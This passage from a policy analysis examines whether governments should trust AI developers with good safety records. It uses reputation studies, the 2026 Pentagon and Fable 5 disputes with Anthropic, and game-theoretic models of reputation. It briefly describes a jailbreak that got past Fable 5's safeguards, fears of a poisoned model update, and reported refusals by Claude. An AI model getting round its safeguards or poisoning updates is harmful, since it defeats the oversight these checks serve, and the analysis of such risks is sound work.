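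Reputation may also affect who gets to speak to lawmakers. Werner (2015) argues in *Gaining Access by Doing Good* that policymakers can't study every firm closely, so they use a firm's reputation for social responsibility to decide whether to admit it to the policy-making process. He predicts that firms with stronger reputations will gain more access. An invitation to testify before Congress, for example, is a much smaller concession than a skipped inspection. A committee can invite a company because it is well known, or because its chief executive will attract press coverage, and then ignore what he says. Any test of the idea has to separate reputation from size, since large companies can afford both good works and lobbyists.

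### Larger penalties for admired firms

An admired company can lose more than an obscure one when it misbehaves. McDonnell and King (2018), in *Order in the Court*, studied 556 jury verdicts between 1998 and 2008 in employment discrimination suits against large American companies, 297 of which found the company liable. American juries in these suits decide first whether the company discriminated and then how much it must pay, so McDonnell and King could measure how a company's reputation affected each decision.

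The study used two Fortune magazine rankings. The Most Admired Companies survey, in which executives and analysts rate firms in their industry, measured general status. The Best Companies to Work For list measured a reputation for treating employees well, the kind of reputation that discrimination most directly contradicts.

High-status companies, one standard deviation above the average, had about a 10% lower probability of being found liable than companies one standard deviation below it. A reputation as a good employer made no detectable difference at this stage. But after a finding of liability, both kinds of standing went with larger punitive damages, which juries award to punish a company and not to compensate the employee:

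| Standing of the company | Predicted punitive damages, low standing | Predicted punitive damages, high standing |
|---|---|---|
| General status | $1.3 million | $3.1 million |
| Reputation as an employer | $1.3 million | $3.6 million |

McDonnell and King attribute both results to jurors' expectations. They argue that jurors interpret uncertain facts in favour of a company they admire, but feel betrayed once they decide that it did wrong.

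The larger damages may have another explanation. If jurors excuse admired companies in doubtful cases, the ones they find liable will tend to have behaved worse and may deserve larger awards. McDonnell and King tried to correct for this with a statistical model that first predicts which companies will lose. The prediction relies partly on how often employees won similar suits in the same state the year before, but the raw correlation between that figure and the verdict in their data is only −0.04, so it may not have helped much. They also controlled for each company's size and profits and for the compensation awarded to the employee, which makes it less likely that jurors set higher damages simply because the companies were rich.

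McDonnell and King's figures leave some doubt about their conclusion that the courts favour prestigious firms. If a high-status company has a 48% chance of losing and a low-status one has a 58% chance, multiplying each by the predicted damages gives an expected punishment of about $1.5 million for the first and $0.8 million for the second. By this rough measure, a trial costs a high-status company more on average.

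If government officials react as jurors do, a safety reputation is partly a bond that a developer forfeits when someone proves it broke its word. This would strengthen the case for believing developers with good records, because an opportunist who expected to be exposed would be reluctant to build such a reputation. But the bond only works if someone can prove the breach, and until then the same reputation makes people slower to believe the accusation. Jurors also have less to lose than regulators by punishing a company, because they don't need its future cooperation. Studies of car recalls raise a similar question about customers and also bear on how long reputations last.

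### A code without sanctions

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme shows how a group of companies can gain a better reputation without behaving better than their competitors. The main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created it in 1989, after a disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so a careful firm could do little to improve its reputation while others had accidents.

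Every member of the association had to adopt Responsible Care, which contained more than 100 management practices. These specified what companies had to set up but not what they had to achieve. One required the "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without setting an amount, so a company could have met it by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the results to the association, signed by its chief executive. Nobody outside had to verify them. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the time of the main study the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

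King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members became cleaner. The EPA requires factories to report their emissions of listed chemicals to its Toxic Release Inventory every year, whether or not they belong to any programme. King and Lenox used reports from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and estimated each facility's expected pollution from its size and type of product. They classed facilities as dirty if they emitted more than expected and clean if they emitted less.

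Companies that were dirtier than others in their sectors were more likely to be members of Responsible Care. After the programme began, members improved no faster than non-members, and in some models they improved more slowly. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, but the faster progress after 1990 came from companies outside the programme. A government that had inspected companies less because they were members would have been lenient towards companies that tended to be dirtier and were improving no faster than the rest.

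The finding that members did worse is less secure than the finding that they did no better. Members might have reported their emissions more honestly than other companies, and so looked dirtier by comparison. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, the negative effect was no longer statistically significant. But that comparison depends on the few companies that joined or left after 1990, since the number of members grew only from 130 to 160. The study also measured only toxic emissions, and members may have improved in other areas the code covered, such as preparing for emergencies.

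King and Lenox describe a common code as a potential "smoke screen". Without one, companies would respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders could use those differences to tell careful firms from careless ones. A common code leads to pooling, where outsiders can no longer tell them apart, even if careful firms wrote the code and sincerely support it. The White House Accord poses the same risk.

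The chemical industry later changed the programme. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative responded to the research by saying that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that a mandatory security programme now included third-party verification. Lenox told the newspaper that the industry was getting cleaner mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production.

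### Boeing's delegated inspectors

The most serious recent case of a regulator misplacing its trust involves the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which has strong legal powers. The FAA must certify every new type of airliner, but it has long let manufacturers' employees do much of the work on its behalf. At Boeing, the company selected and paid these employees. The FAA delegates to many manufacturers because it lacks the staff and specialised knowledge to check everything itself, so the arrangement was not exactly a reward for Boeing's good record. But the FAA could hardly have delegated so much to a company it expected to mislead it.

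Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading caused new flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. An international panel of aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS, and had been too little involved, to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. The House transportation committee concluded in September 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA, and that some Boeing employees acting for the FAA had known about safety problems and not reported them.

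In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, mostly to airlines and the victims' families. The penalties came only after people had died. The FAA had the power to inspect the software much more closely, but didn't use that power enough. Legal authority makes it safer to trust a company only when the regulator still has people who understand the product without depending on the company for their information.

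Boeing's earlier safety record could not have revealed the fault in MCAS either, because the software was new to the 737, which had flown for half a century without it. A long record is most informative when a company is doing roughly what it did before. This makes it less useful for judging AI developers, whose main business is building models more capable than any they have already built.

### When leniency was deserved

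The clearest case of deserved leniency is the EPA's treatment of factories with clean records that reported their own violations. Inspectors had visited such factories before and could visit again. They could measure compliance with environmental rules, and a factory that broke them could be fined whether or not it had joined the programme. Responsible Care had no outside inspection and no penalties of its own, although the EPA's inventory made its failure visible. The FAA could inspect and punish Boeing but knew too little about what it was approving.

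The nuclear industry's peer-inspection institute, mentioned earlier as a possible model for AI, had advantages that King and Lenox thought Responsible Care lacked. Few companies were involved, and government regulation limited competition between them. The institute also had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses the plants and which one scholar called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice gave the commission its assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that effective programmes rely on pressure from outside groups or the threat of regulation, and need clear and impartial evaluation.

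Some of these conditions hold for AI. Only a few companies develop frontier models, so a regulator could get to know each one well. CAISI, UK AISI and METR repeatedly examine models or reports, but mostly with the developers' consent. Frontier developers also compete fiercely, unlike the owners of nuclear plants.

Outsiders can measure how public models behave, but no equivalent of the Toxic Release Inventory requires every developer to report the same facts each year, in the same units, about how it handles unreleased models. Without such reports, officials can't easily compare developers that have made a promise with those that haven't, the way King and Lenox compared chemical companies.

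The EU's AI Act provides for fines on developers of general-purpose models, and California's SB 53 provides for civil penalties. But both laws are new, and a developer deciding whether to break its word has few past cases to judge the consequences by. By contrast, the EPA and the FAA had legal powers and decades of experience when they chose to trust a company, so their leniency is poor evidence of how a government would treat a developer it had little power to inspect. That government might trust the developer more because it had no choice, or less because it couldn't check.

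Even good data from regulated industries might not apply to the AI dangers that worry people most. King and Lenox used data on routine emissions rather than accidents because accidents are too rare to reveal much about a firm. A company with a 26% chance of causing a disaster each year would still have about a 5% chance of going ten years without one. Ten years without a disaster therefore rules out only very high risk, and no frontier developer has sold models as powerful as today's for anything close to that long. To learn faster, a regulator would have to count smaller, more frequent failures, such as security breaches, missed tests and late incident reports, and would need the legal power to find failures that developers had not reported.

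## How governments and the public received AI developers' restraint in 2026

In February 2026 the Trump administration told military contractors to stop doing business with Anthropic, and in June it forced the company to switch off its two most capable models. Anthropic had spent years telling governments that it was careful. If governments treated AI developers with good records more leniently, as the EPA treated cleaner factories, Anthropic should have been among the first to benefit. But both disputes involved more than safety, so the part the company's record played in each is not obvious.

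### Two limits on military use

In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the history of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this period, Anthropic's terms forbade the military to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. Lin found that the Pentagon had not treated these limits as a security risk.

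Much of the Pentagon's trust in Anthropic was based on checks. Officials had vetted the company, and the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it for operations. Anthropic can't see what the military asks Claude to do and can't alter a model once the military has it, so it had to rely on the Pentagon's word that it would respect the two limits. Usually the question is whether a government can trust a developer's word.

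In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its limits and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that Congress had not written existing surveillance law with AI in mind. Refusing a customer for safety reasons is a form of restraint, as withholding a model is, but here the customer was also the government that had to judge the restraint.

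Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon's other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without limits. Congress created the supply chain risk label for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems. Lin later pointed out that a company could hardly be both a threat to national security and essential to it.

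Amodei refused on 26 February, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

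Anthropic's refusal was a costly signal. The company knew what Hegseth had threatened when it refused, and it later told the court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. An opportunistic company would probably have signed. A less flattering explanation is that many of Anthropic's employees and customers had chosen it because of limits like these, so dropping them would have been expensive too. But this is how Fearon's tied hands are supposed to work, since Anthropic's public commitments had made it costly to back down.

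It would be unfair to call OpenAI careless for signing its agreement. Amodei told his staff that the agreement's "safety layer" was "safety theater", but he was a competitor who had just lost the customer, and Lin had no reason to examine OpenAI's terms.

### Sincerity as a reason for distrust

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, wrote the four-page memo that justified the designation. He objected to Anthropic's contract terms and to what he described as its demand for a role in approving military operations. He also complained about its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and about an Anthropic executive who had questioned how the military was using Claude. He warned that the company could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a war. The government backed away from this claim after Anthropic presented evidence that it had no such access, and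 then argued that the company might poison a future version of the model.

On 27 August Lin ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's speech. She reasoned that many of the Pentagon's technology suppliers could tamper with an update. Anthropic differed only in that officials said they couldn't trust it, and they based that distrust largely on its public statements. Michael had also emailed Amodei the day after the designation to say he thought they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract, which would be odd if he suspected the company of sabotage.

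If Lin is right, the way Anthropic built its reputation harmed the company. A developer builds a reputation for safety partly by announcing what it will not do, and the Pentagon took such announcements as an attempt to apply public pressure. The government insisted it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly, but Lin found that it had not proved this. A quiet refusal by another developer would have been a useful comparison, but according to Hegseth, no other supplier had raised the issue.

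Hegseth had also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit upheld that designation on 25 September by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered necessary.

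The evidence for that fear was fairly thin. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the court thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The court also cited cases in which Claude had refused government requests, although Anthropic later resolved them. In the California case, the government emphasized refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude.

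Still, the appeals court's reasoning shows that a costly record of restraint can make a developer believable and also give a government more reason to worry. The judges accepted that Anthropic was sincere, and its sincerity made the Pentagon's fear more reasonable. A company that would risk billions of dollars to keep a limit is more likely to train that limit into its next model than a company that will sell whatever the customer wants. A customer who wants a product without conditions may therefore prefer the second company, even though a regulator would prefer the first.

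The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, defends the Pentagon on similar grounds. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects to a vital supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of its technology, because commanders then can't be sure what it will do. This argument doesn't assume that Anthropic is dishonest. The obvious reply is that the Pentagon could have bought its AI elsewhere, as Lin said it was free to do, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch.

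Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in the appeals court, arguing that a supplier that openly enforces limits on its product has not given the government grounds to blacklist it under the supply chain law (Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). At the hearing in May, the two judges who later formed the majority had stressed how unpredictable AI models are. Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). GPT, Gemini and Grok are equally unpredictable, so unpredictability can't explain why the Pentagon blacklisted only Anthropic.

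### Where the Pentagon case stands

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had extended a law aimed at hostile foreign actors to potentially every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

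Unless the court changes the result, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. Other federal agencies can still use it. Michael told CNBC on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, that the company was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports him saying that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. His description made Anthropic sound much less cooperative than it appears in the court record. By Lin's account, the company had offered to give up all but two of its restrictions.

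Anthropic's warnings about AI have also been used against it. Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, reported that a Trump-aligned group had urged the court not to rehear the case, citing the company's own statements about the threats from frontier models. A developer that warns of a danger wants officials to be more careful with AI in general, but it can't control whether they start with the developer itself.

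Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from retired senior officers, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity. But someone can think the government broke the law without having an opinion on whether Anthropic's restraint is credible. A brief from a free-speech group such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation is little evidence of whether its members would let Anthropic test its own models.

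Other parts of the government still wanted Anthropic's technology. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying Mythos around April, while the Pentagon was defending its claim that the company was dangerous. The two agencies may have trusted Anthropic, or wanted the model so badly that trust didn't matter much.

### The order against Fable 5

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which described a voluntary programme for the government to test frontier models for 30 days before release. A clause specified that nothing in that part of the order authorised a compulsory licence or permit for new AI models. Officials had until July to create the programme.

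A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Fable is a version of Mythos with safeguards against misuse, which users generally found too strict. Within days, the government learned of a jailbreak that bypassed some of those safeguards. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reported that Amazon had found it. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, so it had little reason to invent a problem.

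Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote the most detailed early analysis in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. By his account, officials demanded that Anthropic withdraw Fable, but the company did not do so. He stresses that outsiders did not know how severe the jailbreak was, how specific the officials had been, or why Anthropic left the model up.

The government then used export controls. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Willison (2026) reports running a script that called the model once a minute and lost access at 9:59 p.m.

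The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so it went further than the company's own limits on Mythos Preview, which had let its staff use the model. Ball mentions reports that Anthropic had to suspend all internal use.

Anthropic complained that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, with no details in writing. The technique was essentially to ask Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, this turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. The company said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

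In late June the Commerce Department let Anthropic give Mythos to selected organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the export controls on both Mythos and Fable. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, reports that Anthropic made three promises in return. It would search for security problems itself and fix them, tell the government when it found people using its models maliciously, and help write standards for later models. Neither side disclosed what Anthropic had changed in Fable.

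### Enmity, approval, danger or error

Ball thinks politics decided the case. Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court, had opposed the administration over export controls and state AI laws, and supported Democratic candidates. He also argues that a frontier developer now needs the government's explicit approval before a release, whatever the executive order says. Ball had joined a brief on Anthropic's side in the Pentagon case, so he is not neutral, but he criticises both sides and says a company with such enemies was naive to release Fable without clearing it first.

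His explanation combines two causes, enmity and an unwritten requirement for approval. If enmity was the cause, the administration should have been gentler with a developer it liked, whereas under an approval requirement it should have treated even its friends much the same once their models became powerful enough.

Within weeks, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a few government-approved partners because of the model's advanced capabilities. Suppose someone had thought that enmity and a general need for approval were equally likely to explain the Fable order, and had expected officials to restrict OpenAI's next powerful model 30% of the time if the cause was enmity and 80% of the time if it was a general need for approval. The request to OpenAI would raise their probability for a general need for approval from 50% to about 73%.

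Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's wording also supports this. When he lifted the controls, he wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, although the president had signed an order four weeks earlier disclaiming any power to require approval.

The government said it issued the order because it had found a specific security risk. If so, the risk should have been discovered before the order and fixed before the order was withdrawn. A credible source did discover the risk before the order, but nobody outside can confirm that it was fixed. The terms Anthropic accepted were general promises about future conduct that would have suited almost any dispute about almost any model.

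Anthropic's claim that GPT-5.5 could find the same bugs is a serious objection to the government's account, because an order against Fable could then have done little to stop people from finding them. But officials may have worried more about the safeguards than about the particular bugs. Fable is Mythos with guardrails, and if users could get past them, Anthropic would in effect have released Mythos to the public. Anthropic answered that the jailbreak was narrow and didn't unlock the whole model. The company was probably better placed than the Commerce Department to judge this, but it also had a strong commercial reason to say so.

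Anthropic treated the order as an error about how serious the jailbreak was. If that was right, the government should have withdrawn it quickly, and without asking for much, once its experts had looked at the evidence. The controls lasted 18 days and ended in stages, which is fast for a federal agency but slow for correcting a simple mistake that was costing an American company sales every day. The three terms were mild enough that a company that advertises its safety work could accept them without changing much, which fits Anthropic's view. But officials who had got a real fix and wanted a few promises to announce with it would have been just as likely to set such terms.

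Several causes together explain the facts best. Officials heard about a real flaw of uncertain size in a model whose maker had told them its capabilities were dangerous. They then discovered they had no agreed procedure for dealing with it, and the unwritten approval system that Ball describes seems to have developed in response. Enmity may have made officials quicker to act and Anthropic slower to cooperate, but the other causes could have produced much the same order without it.

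### What Anthropic's caution was worth in June

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and kept models of its class from the general public for two more months, until it released Fable. This was part of the longest delay on Amodei's list, and the administration that issued the order could see it happening. Yet officials gave Anthropic less than an evening to respond. If the delay had made the company credible, one would expect them to have given its account of the jailbreak some weight, or at least to have allowed it a few days to reply in writing.

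Ball tells a parable about a drug company that skips a voluntary safety programme because it has already paused sales to do its own study. When patients end up in hospital, officials use the company's own talk of safety against it. Ball invented the dialogue, and no official has said anything like it about Anthropic on the record. But the officials' reaction resembles the larger punitive damages that McDonnell and King found for admired companies. The parable also shows how a careful developer could easily mistake its own restraint for a substitute for an outside test.

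Officials acted as though Mythos was as dangerous as Anthropic claimed, but they doubted that its safeguards worked as well as the company said. It was sensible to treat the two claims differently, because a developer that admits its product is dangerous invites regulation, whereas every developer will say that its safeguards are good. Critics of Mythos pointed out that such an admission also brings publicity, which partly offsets the risk of regulation. By June, however, UK AISI had tested the model, so officials no longer had to rely on Anthropic's word about the danger.

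### The same administration and OpenAI

Comparing the administration's treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI comes closest to testing whether officials judge the same conduct differently depending on which developer does it.

| Model | What the developer did or planned | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Limited it to selected partners | White House objected to wider access |
| GPT-5.5 | Released it broadly | Sacks praised the release |
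| Fable 5 | Released it publicly with safeguards | Commerce ordered it suspended for foreign nationals |
| GPT-5.6 | Planned a full release | White House asked for approved partners only |

The table's entries after GPT-5.5 considerably weaken the case for favouritism. By the end of June, the administration had restricted both companies, and OpenAI was complaining that such a process should not become "the long-term default". The entries up to GPT-5.5 do make a good case, because Sacks mocked one company and applauded the other even though he thought their models about equally capable.

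Anthropic still faced the more severe measure, a binding order, while OpenAI received a request. This could reflect a grudge, but Anthropic had already released its model and, according to Ball, declined to withdraw it, whereas OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5.6 in full. A government has less need to issue an order when a company might still agree to a request. It is not known what the White House would have done if OpenAI had refused.

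The comparison is also a weak test because it covers only four models from two companies, and those models had different capabilities and safeguards. Nobody reported an equivalent jailbreak of GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 to the government at the time. Policy also changed quickly. Sacks made his remark about five weeks before the executive order, when the administration was still boasting of its light-touch regulation, so the change from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 might show only that officials had become more worried. When he made the remark, Sacks was vice chair of an advisory council and had already left his role as the White House's AI czar, so his praise did not commit any agency.

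The two companies also differed in more than reputation, since Anthropic was suing the government while OpenAI was supplying the Pentagon. Even if officials had clearly treated OpenAI better, it would be impossible to tell whether they were punishing Anthropic for its caution, its lawsuit or its politics. In a better test, the same agency would find similar flaws in two developers' models within a few weeks of each other, ideally with a company such as Google or Meta in place of Anthropic or OpenAI.

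The comparison counts against the idea that Anthropic's record earned it special leniency. If officials had been relying on that record, they should have been lenient with Fable, because Anthropic had the longer public history of restraint and had already spent months studying the underlying system.

### Britain and the European Union

British officials had less need to judge Anthropic's character, because UK AISI tested Mythos Preview itself. But no British law requires developers to hand over a model before release, so the institute depends on companies for access. A developer's record of cooperation therefore affects whether officials expect to be able to run a test at all, and how much they fear losing access if they publish results the company dislikes.

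The European Union relies on legal powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can require a developer to supply specified information by a deadline. If the developer gives an incorrect or misleading answer, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million.

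A good reputation doesn't exempt a company from answering the Commission's requests. But fines deter false answers only if the Commission has a decent chance of detecting them, and officials may not detect many if they can only compare a company's documents with one another.

In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission told AI developers that they could expect more trust if they signed its code of practice. Developers who didn't sign might receive more requests for information, because officials would know less about how they were complying. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

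If the Commission follows through, Meta will face more questions than Anthropic about models of similar ability. This would be a rare case of a government openly inspecting one AI developer less than another because that developer had made a commitment. Its conduct before signing would count for very little. The commitment is as easy to copy as membership of Responsible Care was, but the Commission can check whether signatories are keeping to the code and withdraw its trust if they aren't.

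### What the public thinks of AI companies

Many Americans distrusted AI companies well before the disputes of 2026. In an August 2024 survey of 5,410 US adults, published in April 2025, the Pew Research Center found that 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Pew also surveyed 1,013 AI experts, and 55% of them gave the same answer.

In the same surveys, 62% of the public and 53% of the experts had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. The public was therefore about as doubtful of the government as of the companies. Many voters would doubt a politician's ability to take over from the companies, though she might think they wanted her to if she read only the figure for companies.

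Pew asked about responsible development, which is a slightly different question from whether companies can regulate themselves. A person might think that most developers are irresponsible but that one or two could safely regulate themselves, or that all of them mean well but still need a regulator. The NBC News poll is less relevant because it covered attitudes to AI in general, and somebody can dislike AI for its effect on jobs while thinking that Anthropic or Google handles dangerous models well.

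Neither question compared one developer with another, so the answers can't show whether Anthropic's or OpenAI's delays have persuaded the public of anything. A pollster could find out fairly cheaply by describing the same withheld model to all respondents, telling half that Anthropic had withheld it and half that Meta had, and asking everyone whether the government should still test it. If the two groups gave the same answers, politicians who left a developer alone because of its good record could not expect much credit from voters.

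## Whether safety reputations last

A developer's good record is useful to a government only if the good behaviour continues. Even an opportunistic developer has reasons to behave well for a while, since a good reputation brings contracts and influence, and a lapse could destroy that reputation. For more than forty years, game theorists have been working out how long those reasons hold.

In a puzzle about chain stores, a monopolist has shops in many towns and faces a possible local competitor in each, one town after another. The economist Reinhard Selten pointed out that if everybody thinks ahead, the monopolist can't scare off later competitors by starting a ruinous price war in the first town, even though doing so seems worthwhile. In the last town there is nobody left to scare, so the monopolist won't fight there. It then has no reason to fight in the town before that, and so on back to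 the first.

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, and Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, resolved the puzzle by assuming that competitors are slightly unsure of the monopolist's motives. If competitors can't rule out that the monopolist enjoys fighting, an ordinary monopolist can profit by acting as if it does.

In Kreps and Wilson's worked example, competitors see a 10% chance that the monopolist is a real fighter, and each enters if a fight seems less than 50% likely. With five or more towns left, even an ordinary monopolist would certainly fight, so nobody enters. With four left, it might give in, but entering is still too risky. The first challenge comes with three towns left. If competitors saw only a 1% chance that the monopolist was a real fighter, the first challenge would come with six towns left, whether the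 chain began with twenty towns or two thousand.

Both types of monopolist fight in the early towns, so the belief that the monopolist is a real fighter stays at 10% until near the end. An opportunistic AI developer could likewise imitate a careful one for as long as it expects enough future occasions when it will want officials to believe it. Officials could safely rely on its restraint during that time, but even a long record of restraint would not make it any more likely that the developer is careful.

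### What a lapse would cost

Most firms don't know when their last occasion will come, and a simpler condition then applies. Let D be the one-off gain from a lapse, R the yearly value of the firm's reputation, and d the weight the firm puts on next year relative to this one. A lapse brings in D now and costs R in every later year, so the firm keeps its restraint if

D ≤ R × (d + d² + d³ + …) = R × d/(1 − d)

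With R = 50 and d = 0.9, a firm that lapses loses 45 for next year, 40.5 for the year after and so on, a total of 450. It would therefore be tempted by a gain of 500 but not by one of 300. If d is only 0.8, the total falls to 200, and a gain of 300 is enough to tempt it.

This condition does not involve the firm's type. In *Reputations in Repeated Games*, Mailath and Samuelson (2013) distinguish theories of reputation based on hidden types from those in which "reputation" is only a name for a pattern in which others trust the firm until it misbehaves. This pattern is one of several possible outcomes, and it depends on officials detecting lapses and withholding trust for long enough afterward. If they forgave the firm after three years, it would lose only 122 from a lapse. If they discovered only half of all lapses, its expected loss would be 225. Either loss is smaller than the gain of 300,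 so the firm would still benefit from lapsing.

The National Security Agency reportedly used Mythos during the Pentagon dispute, which suggests that governments may find it hard to stay angry with a developer whose models they want.

### Rising stakes and a race that may end

The condition above treats D and R as constant, which is unrealistic for AI because a more capable model is usually more profitable to release. Suppose a firm faces a new temptation each year, worth 100 in the first year and growing by half each year after that. The fifth year's temptation is worth 506, which is above the limit of 450.

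An opportunist that foresaw this would lapse sooner. If it is going to lose its reputation in the fifth year anyway, behaving well in the fourth protects only one more year's value, 45, and means giving up 338. So it would lapse in the fourth year, and by the same reasoning in the third, the second and the first. Officials who knew it was an opportunist would never trust it. Some doubt about its type can slow this unravelling, as it does for the chain store.

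R may grow as well. If it rose by 5% a year, the limit in the first year would be about 860 instead of 450. Rising stakes therefore destroy a reputation only when the temptation grows faster than the reputation's value. For a developer that sells mainly to banks and hospitals, the value of being trusted might grow as fast as its sales.

A firm that expects the race to be decided soon gives its future reputation less weight. The weight d reflects both ordinary impatience and the chance that the firm's reputation will still matter next year. Suppose a firm would normally use a d of 0.9 but sees a one-in-nine chance each year that the race ends and its reputation stops mattering. Its d falls to 0.9 × 8/9 = 0.8, and its limit falls to 200. If the chance is one in three, d is 0.6 and the limit is 75.

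When a developer tells officials that AI will transform the world within a few years, it also gives them a reason to discount its reputation, because a firm that expects to become very powerful may also expect to need other people's approval less. The developer could answer that winning the race might instead make trust more valuable, since people would be afraid of the winner.

eBay provides some evidence of how people behave when they are about to leave a market. Cabral and Hortaçsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, found that sellers received more negative feedback just before leaving the site than their average over their whole time on it. They may have stopped protecting their reputations because they were about to leave, or left because their ratings had got worse.

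### Why imperfect monitoring wears reputations down

Officials often can't tell whether a developer has lapsed. They may learn of a security breach, for example, without knowing whether the company was careless or unlucky. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) proved that under imperfect monitoring, a player that only imitates a committed type can't permanently keep a reputation for behaviour that goes against its short-term interests, because others will eventually find out.

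Suppose a serious incident happens in 10% of years at a careful firm and in 30% of years at one that cuts corners. If officials think a firm is 50% likely to be careful, one incident lowers that to 25%, by Bayes' rule. If they start at 99%, it falls only to about 97%. A highly trusted firm can therefore cut corners for a year with almost no damage to its reputation.

But if it does so every year, it will have about three incidents a decade. After thirty typical years, officials' belief that it is careful will have fallen from 99% to about 50%. A reputation that does not last for ever can therefore still last for decades. Closer inspection would shorten that time. If officials received equally informative evidence every month, the same fall would take thirty months.

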